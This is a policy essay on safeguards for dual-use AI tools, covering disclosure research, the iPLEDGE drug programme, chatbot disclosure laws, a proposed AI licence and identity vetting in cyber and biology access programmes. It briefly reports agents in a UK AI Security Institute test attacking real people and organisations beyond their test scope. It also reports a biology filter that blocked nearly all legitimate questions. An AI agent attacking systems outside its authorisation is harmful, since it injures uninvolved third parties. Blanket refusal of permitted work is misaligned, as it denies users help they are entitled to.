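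Ben-Shahar illustrates accumulation with a mortgage form that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned using careful experiments. The new version scored well in the laboratory, but a borrower closing a real loan receives it as one of at least 50 forms. Each disclosure that lawmakers add uses up a little of the public's attention and makes the others less effective, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total number.

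An AI provider has more control than the Bureau because it designs most of the screens a new user sees. If it wants people to read a warning about internet access, it can remove less important warnings, though it may not want to because its lawyers probably asked for them.

Critics think the book goes too far. One reply in The Regulatory Review argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Another there accepts that disclosure mostly fails but calls it "a fig leaf" and blames governments for not regulating companies properly. On that view, replacing a rule with even a well-written warning is a loss.

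In their research review *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, yet they conclude that in many cases it has little effect on the people who receive it. The disclosures that do work tend to be short, easy to compare and available when the reader has a choice to make. In one randomised experiment, some older Americans choosing a Medicare drug plan got a letter comparing what the plans would cost them personally. Of this group, 28% switched plans, against 17% of the comparison group, and the letter lowered predicted costs by about $100 a year on average. In another, payday borrowers who saw the dollar cost of their loan beside the much lower cost of credit card debt borrowed a little less, though the effect was only marginally significant.

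Small differences in presentation can matter because people put so little effort into interpreting what they read. *US News* used to list the colleges it ranked from 26 to 50 alphabetically, with each one's rank alongside. A change in a college's rank had no measurable impact until the magazine began listing these colleges in order of rank.

A simple notice often isn't enough to change what people do, however. Experimenters who replaced a long mutual fund prospectus with a summary found no measurable effect on people's investments. In Mexico, giving parents information about their children's weight made their beliefs substantially more accurate, but researchers found no significant change in behaviour. Users could likewise understand a provider's notice without acting on it.

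Loewenstein and colleagues think that when disclosure works, it often does so by changing the behavior of the people who have to disclose. In one study they cite, outsiders began publicly grading companies on their environmental records. Companies with poor grades then improved their performance on toxic chemical releases, compared with companies that had better grades or none. People living near the factories could benefit even if they never read the grades.

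This is encouraging for third parties because it suggests giving the information to a different audience. Requiring AI providers to publish how often they catch approved users attacking strangers might protect strangers better than giving users another warning. But disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe "moral licensing", where an adviser who has admitted a conflict of interest feels freer to act on it. Similarly, a provider that has displayed a warning might come to feel that the user is responsible for whatever happens next.

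### A drug programme that tells, tests and times

The US programme for the acne drug isotretinoin goes much further than a warning. Isotretinoin can cause life-threatening birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant, so the programme aims to protect someone other than the person who wants access. The patient also wants to avoid the harm, which should make this a favourable case for mandated information.

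The programme, called iPLEDGE, began in 2005. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes how patients, prescribers, pharmacies and wholesalers all had to register in a single database. A woman who could become pregnant signed a consent form, had two negative pregnancy tests and named two forms of contraception. Each month she had another test and more counselling, and again named her two methods, which had to match those her doctor had entered. Patients also had to answer monthly comprehension questions and collect the drug within seven days, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's programme page, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

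A patient must also start using both forms of contraception, or declare that she is abstaining from sex, at least 30 days before treatment. This works as a preparation delay, except that the requester does the preparing, to protect a child she might conceive.

*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) compared iPLEDGE with SMART, the programme it replaced, among 8,344 patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation, in California. Fetal exposures fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were only 29 exposures, and the 95% range for iPLEDGE's effect ran from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase, so the study can't show that iPLEDGE made no difference. It also can't show how many pregnancies there would have been with no programme, because SMART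 was a prevention programme too.

Kaiser had earlier tried linking the drug to a negative pregnancy test. More patients had tests, but *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* found an exposure rate of 0.21% before the change and 0.23% after. The most common reason for an exposure was that the patient hadn't used two contraceptives. A negative test shows that a patient isn't pregnant that day, but it doesn't prevent her from becoming pregnant later.

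*Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 pregnancies under iPLEDGE between 2006 and 2017, with the annual rate peaking at 0.65% in the first year and then settling between 0.3% and 0.5%.

Rates in some other countries have been similar. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* estimates 3.5 to 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in Germany, and cites 3.3 to 6.5 in the United States and 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada. Canada's programme includes written consent, two negative pregnancy tests and two contraceptives, but it is voluntary, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. France had a much lower rate, between 0.32 and 0.95. The studies cover different years and count pregnancies differently, and the American figures start in 1997, well before iPLEDGE,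 so they can't be used to rank the programmes. But they offer little support for the claim that iPLEDGE's extra strictness prevented a large number of pregnancies.

The burden is easier to see. A patient who missed her first seven-day window had to wait 19 days before she could try again. Every month, doctors had to document that they had counselled patients about the risk, even patients who couldn't become pregnant. In December 2021 the programme moved to a new computer system, and many patients and pharmacies couldn't log in, which interrupted treatment.

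In February 2026 the FDA approved changes that drop the 19-day wait, let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun, and require documented counselling only at enrolment for patients who can't become pregnant. It then moved the start date from August to 15 November to allow more time for testing the system (*Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November*, 2026).

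The FDA has also eased similar programmes. In April 2025 it ended the pregnancy-risk requirements for another class of drugs, endothelin receptor antagonists. The agency had concluded from two decades of pregnancy data that labelling alone was adequate, according to FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information*. In November 2026 it told the makers of thalidomide and two related cancer drugs to allow some home testing and drop certain patient surveys, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026).

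Most of the isotretinoin patients who became pregnant had heard about the danger many times. Some of them probably forgot a contraceptive pill or took a chance, and explaining the danger again would have made little difference. An AI provider that wants to prevent accidents should therefore look first for a safeguard that still works when a well-informed user is careless.

### What chatbot users must be told, and when

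Utah and California both require some chatbot companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but at different times. Utah's HB 452 (2025) covers mental health chatbots, and the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) sets the timing. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis restates the bill's general rule, and the California Legislature's *CA SB243* contains the rules on minors and users in crisis.

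| Law | What triggers the notice | When the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | First use | "before the Utah user may access the features of the mental health chatbot" |
| Utah HB 452 | No use "within the previous seven days" | At the start of the next interaction |
| Utah HB 452 | The user asks whether it is AI | "any time" the user asks |
| California SB 243 | A reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human" | No set time |
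| California SB 243 | The operator knows that the user is a minor | "at least every three hours" while an interaction continues, with advice to take a break |
| California SB 243 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts | In response, with a referral to a crisis service |

Only Utah's first rule makes the information a condition of access. Under the state's seven-day rule, someone who opens the chatbot once a month gets the notice every time, while someone who talks to it every night, and is presumably more at risk of dependence, may get it only once unless she asks.

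California's three-hour reminder may also miss regular use in shorter sessions. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion for five hours on a Saturday should get the reminder, but if he talks for two hours every evening, he may never see it. The time limits for minors that California enacted in September 2026 may help him more.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a broader early draft of SB 243, which called for a notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, without limiting it to minors. As enacted, the law may require no such notice for an adult who uses a companion that nobody would mistake for a human. That makes sense if the purpose is to prevent deception, but the law does little for adults if the purpose is to discourage dependence, which knowing that the companion is artificial may not be enough to do.

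Utah also has a more general law, SB 226. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it gives businesses a safe harbour (legal protection) if their AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout it. The Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which Utah legislators considered in 2026, appears to have died, according to the legislation tracker Ungovr.

All these notices go to the user and cover either what the chatbot is or where to find help. A parent whose son has been discussing violence with a chatbot receives none of them.

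### Whether "this is not a person" helps

Most people who form attachments to a companion chatbot chose it from an app store knowing what it was, so they learn nothing from a reminder that it isn't human. Some users probably do mistake a chatbot for a human, particularly young children and people who are confused or very ill, and a reminder can correct them.

It might still help by interrupting them. A user who has lost track of time may notice that it is 2 a.m. and go to bed. In that case, the benefit comes from the advice to take a break, and a clock might work as well.

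Reminding people that a chatbot is not a person could also hurt them. Someone who has just told a chatbot about his dead brother may take "I am not a person" as a rebuff, or as a reminder that he has no one else to tell. This is a guess, but research on other warnings gives some reason to take it seriously. Loewenstein and colleagues found much evidence that pictures of diseased organs on cigarette packets reduce demand more than text does, but also some signs that people protect themselves by looking away. They also cite studies in which people who learned they used less electricity than their neighbours began to use more.

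The weight study in Mexico suggests another possibility, that the reminder changes only what users believe. A user might become more certain that her companion is software but stay just as attached to it.

An experiment could separate these effects. The provider would randomly assign adult users to get no reminder, a reminder that the chatbot is artificial, advice to take a break, or both messages, as minors do in California. It would then compare how long people stayed, how lonely they said they were a month later, and how many sought help from another person. Testing only the combined message would not show which part worked. Loewenstein and colleagues had that problem with the Medicare letter, which was both personalised and comparative.

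Session length alone would be a poor measure, because a reminder that makes lonely people close the app and feel worse would look like a success. Similarly, California requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they make, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, but that count can't show how many users called the crisis line or whether calling helped.

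### An AI driver's licence

A few AI safety writers have proposed a more demanding "AI driver's licence". Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would first take an online course on safety and ethics, pass a test and show valid identification. They estimate that this would take 5 to 12 hours. An international body such as ISO, which sets technical standards, would decide what the course covered, and independent organisations would issue the licences. Governments would check that AI companies turned away anyone without one. A single licence, usually permanent, would cover all advanced systems, and applicants would not need a background check.

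The course could prevent some accidents and teach some skills, and the register of licence holders would help investigators. But a person who means harm can pass a test on ethics as easily as anyone else. He could also have an AI model answer the questions for him unless somebody supervises the exam.

The comparison with driving also supports the proposal less than it seems to, because British learners usually spend months preparing and then have to show an examiner that they can drive. A closer model is the five-hour or so online course in research ethics that scientists take before using certain collections of patient records. That course covers one kind of data and a few specific duties, and the scientist usually has an employer who can discipline her. A general AI course would have to serve a novelist, a hospital and a penetration tester, and would probably teach each of them mostly things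 they didn't need.

The proposal would apply to systems in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. Whether a system falls into that category depends largely on what an organisation uses it for, such as screening job applicants. A personnel manager might therefore need a licence to sort CVs, while someone using a general-purpose model to write malware might not.

Cost is another difficulty. If an hour of a user's time is worth $20, the course costs $100 to $240 per person, or $100 million to $240 million for a million users. Suppose its only benefit is preventing accidents that would each do $10,000 of damage. It would have to prevent 10,000 to 24,000 of them to justify its cost, so at least one user in every hundred would have to avoid an accident they would have caused without the training.

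The proposal's sponsors expect competition between licence issuers to keep the price down. It probably would, but it would also reward the issuer with the easiest test. The sponsors acknowledge that users might switch to providers abroad, which is a serious problem for any general licence.

A narrower version is easier to justify. A provider could require training only for people who run agents with most of the safeguards off, and make them show that they can confine an agent to a test network. Training 10,000 such users for 5 to 12 hours each would cost between $1 million and $2.4 million, and preventing one attack on a hospital could save much of that. The exercise would also test the skill itself, which a multiple-choice exam can't.

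### Two notices for the same agent

The same agent can serve to compare a weak notice with a better one. A company offers security testers an AI agent that finds flaws and tries to exploit them. Its lawyers write a notice for the sign-up page:

> AI output may be inaccurate or harmful. You are responsible for using this tool safely, ethically and legally. Clicking "Continue" means you accept these terms.

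A tester can agree to this wording without learning anything. It doesn't identify who could get hurt or what she should do differently, and she sees it weeks before she starts a test. Her agreement may help the company in a dispute, but it is weak evidence that she knew about any particular danger.

The company could instead show her a notice each time she sets up a test:

> This agent can attack any computer it can reach, including computers your client doesn't own. Telling it to stay inside the test may not be enough. Internet access is off until you enter the addresses you have permission to test. We will block all others.

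This version describes one danger, and the tester can act on it immediately. It also matches what happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where agents with internet access targeted real people and organisations. The company keeps a record of the addresses she enters, which makes it harder for her to claim ignorance than a click on "Continue" would.

The technical limit provides most of the protection, and it holds even if the tester skips the notice. The notice explains why the limit is there, so she is less likely to see it as a nuisance and enter a wide range of addresses to get round it. A dishonest tester could still enter a hospital's address and claim permission, so the company has to check that claim another way.

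Someone who runs 20 tests a day will soon stop reading the notice, so the company might show it in full only when she changes the addresses.

### Checking whether people understood

A signature is poor evidence of understanding. US patients who take mifepristone, an abortion drug, must review and sign an agreement form. *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a randomised trial in which patients who took a knowledge test after signing did no better than patients who took it beforehand. Syfrah's summary of the trial's registration lists an enrolment of 637. Patients may already have learned the facts from their clinic, which would make the form redundant rather than confusing.

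The company could easily copy this design by randomly choosing half of its new testers to answer questions before they see the notice and half to answer afterwards. If both groups get the same score, the notice has added nothing to what the testers knew.

It should also compare the two notices with each other. University of Pittsburgh researchers did this with one-page drug handouts, using mifepristone as their example. One handout followed a format the FDA had proposed, and the other also gave the size of the drug's risks and benefits. *Updated Drug Information Handout Outdoes FDA's Version* reports that the version with numbers was more informative and left patients feeling better equipped to decide. Whether people feel equipped is worth recording, but they can feel well informed and still be wrong.

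Good questions make people apply the information. epocrates' *Can patients self-screen for OTC medication abortion?* (2026) describes a study in which 168 patients used a prototype package and label to judge whether they could safely use the drug, and most got it right. For the AI agent, the company might describe a client whose website shares a server with another firm's, and ask whether the client's permission covers the whole server. A tester who has only memorised "only test what you have permission to test" may still wrongly answer yes.

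Such a trial can be small. If 60% of testers would answer correctly after the weak notice and 75% after the better one, a trial with about 150 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a change in rare harms would take many thousands of people.

The company should then measure what testers do, because the Mexican parents understood what they were told and still didn't change their behavior. It could count how many testers enter addresses that their client doesn't own. The better notice comes with the internet switched off, so the trial also needs a third group that sees the weak notice with the same technical limit. If that group makes as few mistakes as the group with the better notice, the limit alone explains the improvement and the company can cut most of the text.

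Some companies will want to make passing the questions a condition of access, as iPLEDGE did with its monthly quiz. People will then retry until they pass, or ask a chatbot for the answers, so the company should judge how well the notice works by people's first attempts. It should also run the trial on its ordinary sign-up pages, with the terms of service, privacy policy and billing form in place, because the mortgage form did well when people had nothing else to read.

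## Checking who is asking and for what purpose

Someone who plans to hurt a stranger can complete a safety course and pass the quiz. To keep such people out, a provider has to vet applicants, which means trying to learn something about them before giving them the tool. Vetting takes up honest applicants' time, exposes some of their private information and wrongly turns some of them away. Whether it is worth these harms depends on how well it separates dangerous applicants from the rest.

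### The two cyber programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Either a developer or an intruder could make this request, so OpenAI proposed to check who was asking. In April it added further tiers for people who identified themselves as defenders, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

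Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company introduced three. Anthropic's ordinary models still block most cyber work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the version of the rules in force in July, set a target of two business days for responding to applicants. The first October version allowed seven, but the company later went back to two days for the lowest tier.

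| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
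| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research on flaws |

### Who the applicant is

Vetting starts with the applicant's identity. Persona, an outside company, checks the photo ID of individuals who apply to Anthropic. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf also shows photo ID.

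For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the organisation does security testing. A penetration-testing firm, which clients hire to attack their own systems, can cite a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A company with its own testers must show that it runs a serious security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance.

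Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, since applicants write their own. This probably keeps out more impostors than a longer form would, because making up answers is much easier than getting an accreditation body to list a firm that doesn't exist.

### What the applicant wants the tool for

Mill's chemist only recorded the buyer's purpose, but an AI provider's reviewers have to judge it, often from a few sentences by the applicant. They can at least check whether it fits everything else they know. If a chain of bakeries asks for help writing exploits, there may be a good explanation, but the reviewer should ask for it. A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a dishonest applicant will choose a purpose that fits.

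OpenAI considers an applicant's intended use, identity and risk, as well as their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion measures benefit and has little to do with danger. A student who wants to practise on her own laptop is no more likely to attack a hospital than an engineer at a large bank, though far fewer people depend on her work. If OpenAI rejected her for this reason, it would be rationing access rather than preventing misuse, and it should tell her that.

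Anthropic also considers whether somebody else could divert the capability or force the applicant to hand over access, and an applicant can fail on those grounds. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use.

### Security controls and limits on use

Once an honest tester is approved, attackers have more reason to steal the tester's account. Red Team applicants must therefore attest that their staff use sign-in methods that a fake login page can't defeat, work on devices the organisation controls and have passed background checks. The organisation must restrict which outside computers its systems can reach, which also guards against unintended attacks like those in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

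An attestation is only as reliable as the organisation that signs it, so a provider should enforce whatever it can. In Anthropic's console, a workspace stays inactive until its key settings meet the tier's rules. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets a similar rule for GPT-6 Cyber, the company's most restricted cyber model, which by default accepts programmatic requests only from approved internet addresses. However, no setting can confirm that an employer carried out a background check.

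Permission also has limits. If an organisation exceeds its allowed number of Red Team users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI keeps the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them and, in most of its products, the user also selects them for a request. Anthropic's approval for cyber work doesn't loosen its safeguards on biology.

The most important limit is probably the one on customers. A firm that wants to use Claude to test its clients' systems needs Anthropic to approve each service separately, and the clients usually receive finished reports rather than prompting the model themselves. Without this limit, one approved firm could give hundreds of unvetted customers access to the model.

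### Logging, review and withdrawal

All these checks happen before the applicant uses the tool. Once she starts, the provider can compare her use with her stated purpose, which is usually better evidence. This is why Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and, by default, a person reviews the flags.

Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the "know your customer" rules for American banks. Besides checking each customer's identity, a bank must learn the customer's normal activity so that it can spot anything abnormal, and it must examine riskier customers more closely.

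The comparison with banks is weak in one respect, because a penetration tester's normal work looks a lot like an intrusion. A bank can notice that a $90,000 cash deposit is unusual for a student, but an AI provider that sees a tester break into a server needs to know whether the server's owner agreed to it, and the conversation may not show that. Reviewers could compare the activity with the list of permitted addresses in the better of the two notices in the previous section.

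Organisations that Anthropic exempts from data retention may have good reasons for wanting the exemption, such as confidentiality obligations to their own customers. But Anthropic then loses much of its ability to notice misuse and has to rely on the checks it made at the start.

After a review, the provider can narrow a user's access instead of removing it. For example, a tester who keeps straying outside her client's systems could lose help with exploits but keep help with analysing malware. This penalty is lighter than a ban, so a reviewer can impose it on weaker evidence.

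### Vetting for biology

Biology programmes put more of the burden on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organisations, requires a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. The institution must confirm that staff can report misconduct, that it has basic controls against insider threats, and that a named person oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and it agrees to cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. This liability gives the institution a reason to supervise its scientists, a check that is missing when an individual ticks a box at home.

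OpenAI also has a family of models for life sciences. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research for more advanced work. Approval for Discovery doesn't include Research. Vetting and monitoring can partly replace each other, and OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, presumably because Research users have passed a harder review.

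Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked nearly every biology question and sent it to a less capable model, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the filter, which cut the number of diverted questions by about 85% in its tests. This mostly helped people asking ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked, so professional drug developers still couldn't use the model for much of their work.

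Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for them, with more permissive safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes Anthropic's most capable model for biology available to vetted organisations. The better filter helped many people without identity checks, which is a good reason to improve the filter before adding an access gate, and to vet only the people whose questions really are dual-use.

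Reviewers can't refuse every request that sounds alarming, because some legitimate research does. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. Reviewers need to know enough biology to see why a plan requires a dangerous step.

### What a verified name can't show

Helton, who works in security, ran into Anthropic's safeguards in April 2026 when he asked about new settings in a common programming tool. He applied to the programme and was approved a few days later. He thought the check "wasn't exactly robust", and found that his approved account could still get help with work that the programme prohibits. This was one person's experience of an earlier version, so it is weak evidence about today's tiers. But it does show that the limits on approved users must not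 depend on their good faith.

Some dangerous applicants have genuine documents. Anthropic points out that US intelligence agencies believe several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in one of these programmes may have a real passport, doctorate and laboratory job. Checking all three would confirm his identity but might not reveal his purpose.

Even close study of what people do can leave their intent unclear. Anthropic cut off a group of researchers in 2026 because their activity looked like work on biological weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which credits The New York Times. Anthropic still doesn't know whether they meant to make a weapon. Cutting them off was reasonable because they had deceived Anthropic about where they were and what the work was for,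 the two things a vetting process most needs to know. Anthropic could not have relied on their being researchers as evidence that the work was safe.

An account can also become risky after it is approved. An employee may develop a grievance, or someone else may take over the account, and the original check can't detect either change.

Like Mill's register, vetting works best against people who fear being traced. Against a well-funded government, the provider has to depend on narrow permissions and monitoring, or withhold the capability.

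### How many honest people a check refuses

In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for a tool and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others.

| | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The check cuts the number of attackers who get in from 100 to 10, but fewer than 2% of the 5,085 people it refuses are dangerous. The percentage is low because very few applicants are malicious, and the check wrongly refuses 5% of the many who are not. A provider should therefore treat a refusal as a precaution and not as a finding about the applicant. If it shared its list of refused applicants with employers or other companies, more than 98% of the people named would be innocent.

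If a wrongful refusal costs an honest applicant $2,000 in lost work, the 4,995 refusals cost about $10 million. If the paperwork and the wait cost each honest applicant who passes $100, that adds $9.5 million. The check is then worthwhile only if the 90 attackers it stops would otherwise have done an average of at least $216,000 of damage each, not counting damage they could still do with another tool.

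An attack on a hospital could easily cost more than that, and an engineered disease could cost far more. A fake recording that gets a teacher into trouble is a serious wrong but will rarely cause that much damage. On these figures, a provider could justify the check for exploits or toxins but would struggle to justify it for everyone who wants to clone a voice.

Narrowing the gate to fewer capabilities can help a great deal. Suppose only 10,000 of the applicants need help with writing exploits, including all 100 attackers, and the provider opens everything else to everybody. The same check now wrongly refuses 495 people and still stops 90 attackers. About 15% of those refused are attackers, and the damage per attacker needed to justify the check falls from $216,000 to about $21,000. However, some attackers may settle for what is available outside the gate. If 20 of them do, they never have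 to apply, and the check stops 72 attackers instead of 90. Anthropic takes roughly this approach when it lets anyone use its ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws.

A second review helps in a different way, by reversing wrongful refusals. Suppose a person reviews each of the original 5,085 refusals, at a cost of $100 each, and clears 80% of the honest applicants but also 10% of the attackers. Wrongful refusals fall from 4,995 to 999, and nine more attackers get in. The honest applicants gain about $8 million and the reviews cost about $500,000, so the second review pays for itself unless the extra attackers would each do more than about $830,000 of damage. A provider might readily accept that trade for a tool that analyses malware, but it should be much more reluctant for one that could help to design a toxin, because wrongly approving a single attacker might do more harm than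 all the refusals together.

A reviewer can only recheck an application well with new evidence, such as a letter from an employer or a better photograph of the passport, because someone who rereads the same form will tend to make the same mistakes.

The least certain figure in the example is the 100 attackers, because no provider can count the attackers it has failed to catch. If there were only 10, the check would block about 555 honest people for each attacker it stopped, instead of about 55. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it refuses or how often it reverses a refusal, though Anthropic has said that it expects to decline some eligible applications by mistake.

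### Who gets left out

The rules themselves exclude some people, most clearly independent researchers. Neither company lets individuals apply for a tier that covers offensive work, although OpenAI says a few have access to Daybreak Red as an exception.

The two companies treat those individuals differently. Anthropic includes its strongest models in every tier and adjusts the safeguards. OpenAI gives an individual with Daybreak Blue fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra it treats her like any other user, even though she has shown her ID and bought a physical security key. The key requirement is also easier for organisations to meet, because OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* allows them to attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

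Small firms have a harder time proving that they are genuine. A penetration-testing firm without an accreditation or a similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and recent evidence of client work, such as a redacted report. Two excellent researchers who set up a company less than a year ago would not meet the registration requirement. But a recent credit for finding a security flaw would get them past this requirement, which seems a fair way to accept good work in place of size. Providers should offer more alternatives like this.

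OpenAI has also promised to reach smaller defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that OpenAI's plans include hospitals, school districts and water utilities. These organisations most need help and are least likely to have a security team with time to fill in the forms.

Access also depends on country. Daybreak isn't available in some regions, and OpenAI says it can't approve people there under its current rules. In biology, a laboratory at an American university can apply for GPT-Rosalind through an academic plan, but a laboratory in Kenya doing the same work needs a business agreement with OpenAI instead.

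People without the right documents may be unable to apply at all. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, undamaged government photo ID that hasn't expired. It rules out digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs. A refugee whose only document is a paper permit could fail, as could someone waiting for a new passport. Nobody seems to have measured how many security researchers this affects. A provider could find out by counting how many applicants give up at the document stage and asking them why.

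The security rules can exclude people the programme has already approved. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a member approved since April explains that his work account wasn't eligible for the stronger sign-in the programme was about to require. OpenAI's support staff suggested switching to a personal address. He opened a new account, passed the identity check again, and was told that he couldn't be verified or that his account was ineligible.

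Others lost access through no fault of their own. In August 2026, several verified members reported in another thread on the same forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their approval had vanished. One had received a welcome email the day before. The fullest account is in the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), where a user wrote that OpenAI's support staff had told him a technical fault had removed his access and he should apply again. He did, and the new check found him ineligible. The staff then said they could neither restore the old result nor change the new one.

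These are a handful of users' own accounts, so they can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI has acknowledged the fault in the verification process and apologised. It hasn't established that everyone affected was wrongly refused the second time, since some of the original approvals may have been mistakes. An affected member can't tell whether the error was in his original approval or in the later refusal.

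### What applicants have to reveal

A selfie check collects biometric data as well as a photograph. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system turns the selfie into a template of the applicant's facial geometry and compares that with the identity document. If the template is stolen, the applicant can't change their face the way they could change a stolen password. The chat service Discord dropped its plan to use Persona for age checks after users objected to sharing their IDs with the company.

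Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic may store ID scans, photographs or video, and facial templates, depending on how it verifies someone. Anthropic says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic views them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them or train models on them. Applicants therefore have to trust both companies with their data, and Anthropic may still have to hand it over in response to a valid legal demand.

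The record of her work may be even more sensitive. A security researcher's conversations can describe unfixed flaws, so a leak would show attackers what to exploit. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the risk. Individual members do not have this option for now.

Providers can reduce these privacy risks and still check applicants. They could keep the applicant's name and the result of the check but delete the selfie after a fixed period. They could also delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks and keep only those a reviewer has flagged. However, slow misuse that becomes visible only after several months may then leave no record.

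Not checking users' identities can also lead to wider restrictions. When the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had no immediate way to check who its users were, according to Techzine, and it withdrew both models. An identity check would have inconvenienced American users and reduced their privacy, but they could have kept using the models.

### Signs of bad vetting

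Applicants and regulators rarely see a provider's error rates, but they can look for signs that something is wrong, such as a refusal without a usable reason. The message that OpenAI's forum users received covers both a failed identity check and an ineligible account, so applicants don't know whether to take a better photograph or give up. OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a result or override the result.

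Providers have a reason to be vague about refusals, since a detailed explanation would help attackers learn what to change. But they could safely say that a document was unreadable, that a region isn't covered or that the evidence was in a different firm's name. If the reason is suspicion, the provider can say that it won't give details and tell the applicant what further evidence would help.

A growing queue is another bad sign. If 500 people apply each week and the reviewers can handle 400, the backlog after ten weeks is 1,000 and a new applicant waits two and a half weeks. Long waits drive away honest applicants with deadlines but not patient attackers. The reviewers also come under pressure to approve people after a quick glance. Anthropic used to manually vet the users it exempted from some of its automated filters, which is possible with a small group but much harder with thousands.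 Its Red Team reviews are now running late, so it gives qualifying applicants access to the lower tier while they wait, which helps with the delay but doesn't shorten the queue.

The third thing to look for is approvals that nobody reviews. A tester approved in January may leave her firm in June, and another company may buy the firm in September. The published rules of the two cyber programmes don't appear to give approvals an expiry date. However, an individual can lose Daybreak access by removing her security key, for example, and OpenAI's biology customers must report any important change to what they said on the form.

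A provider could review a random sample of 200 approved accounts every few months to see whether the users still work where they said and still need access. This would catch out-of-date approvals but very few attackers. In the invented example, 10 of the 94,915 people admitted are malicious, so a sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. To find them, reviewers have to start with accounts whose activity doesn't match their stated purpose.

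## Protecting people who did not ask for access

Vetting protects other people only when the reviewers judge the applicant correctly. A provider can also protect them more directly by asking permission from the person whose voice a user wants to copy, giving software makers time to fix their products, or giving users a model's results without control of the model. If those measures fail, somebody can still help the victim afterwards. Which of these works depends partly on whether anyone can identify the victim before the harm happens.

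| Measure | Must anyone know the victim in advance? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Consent from the person imitated | Yes, at least by voice or face | The provider and the person imitated |
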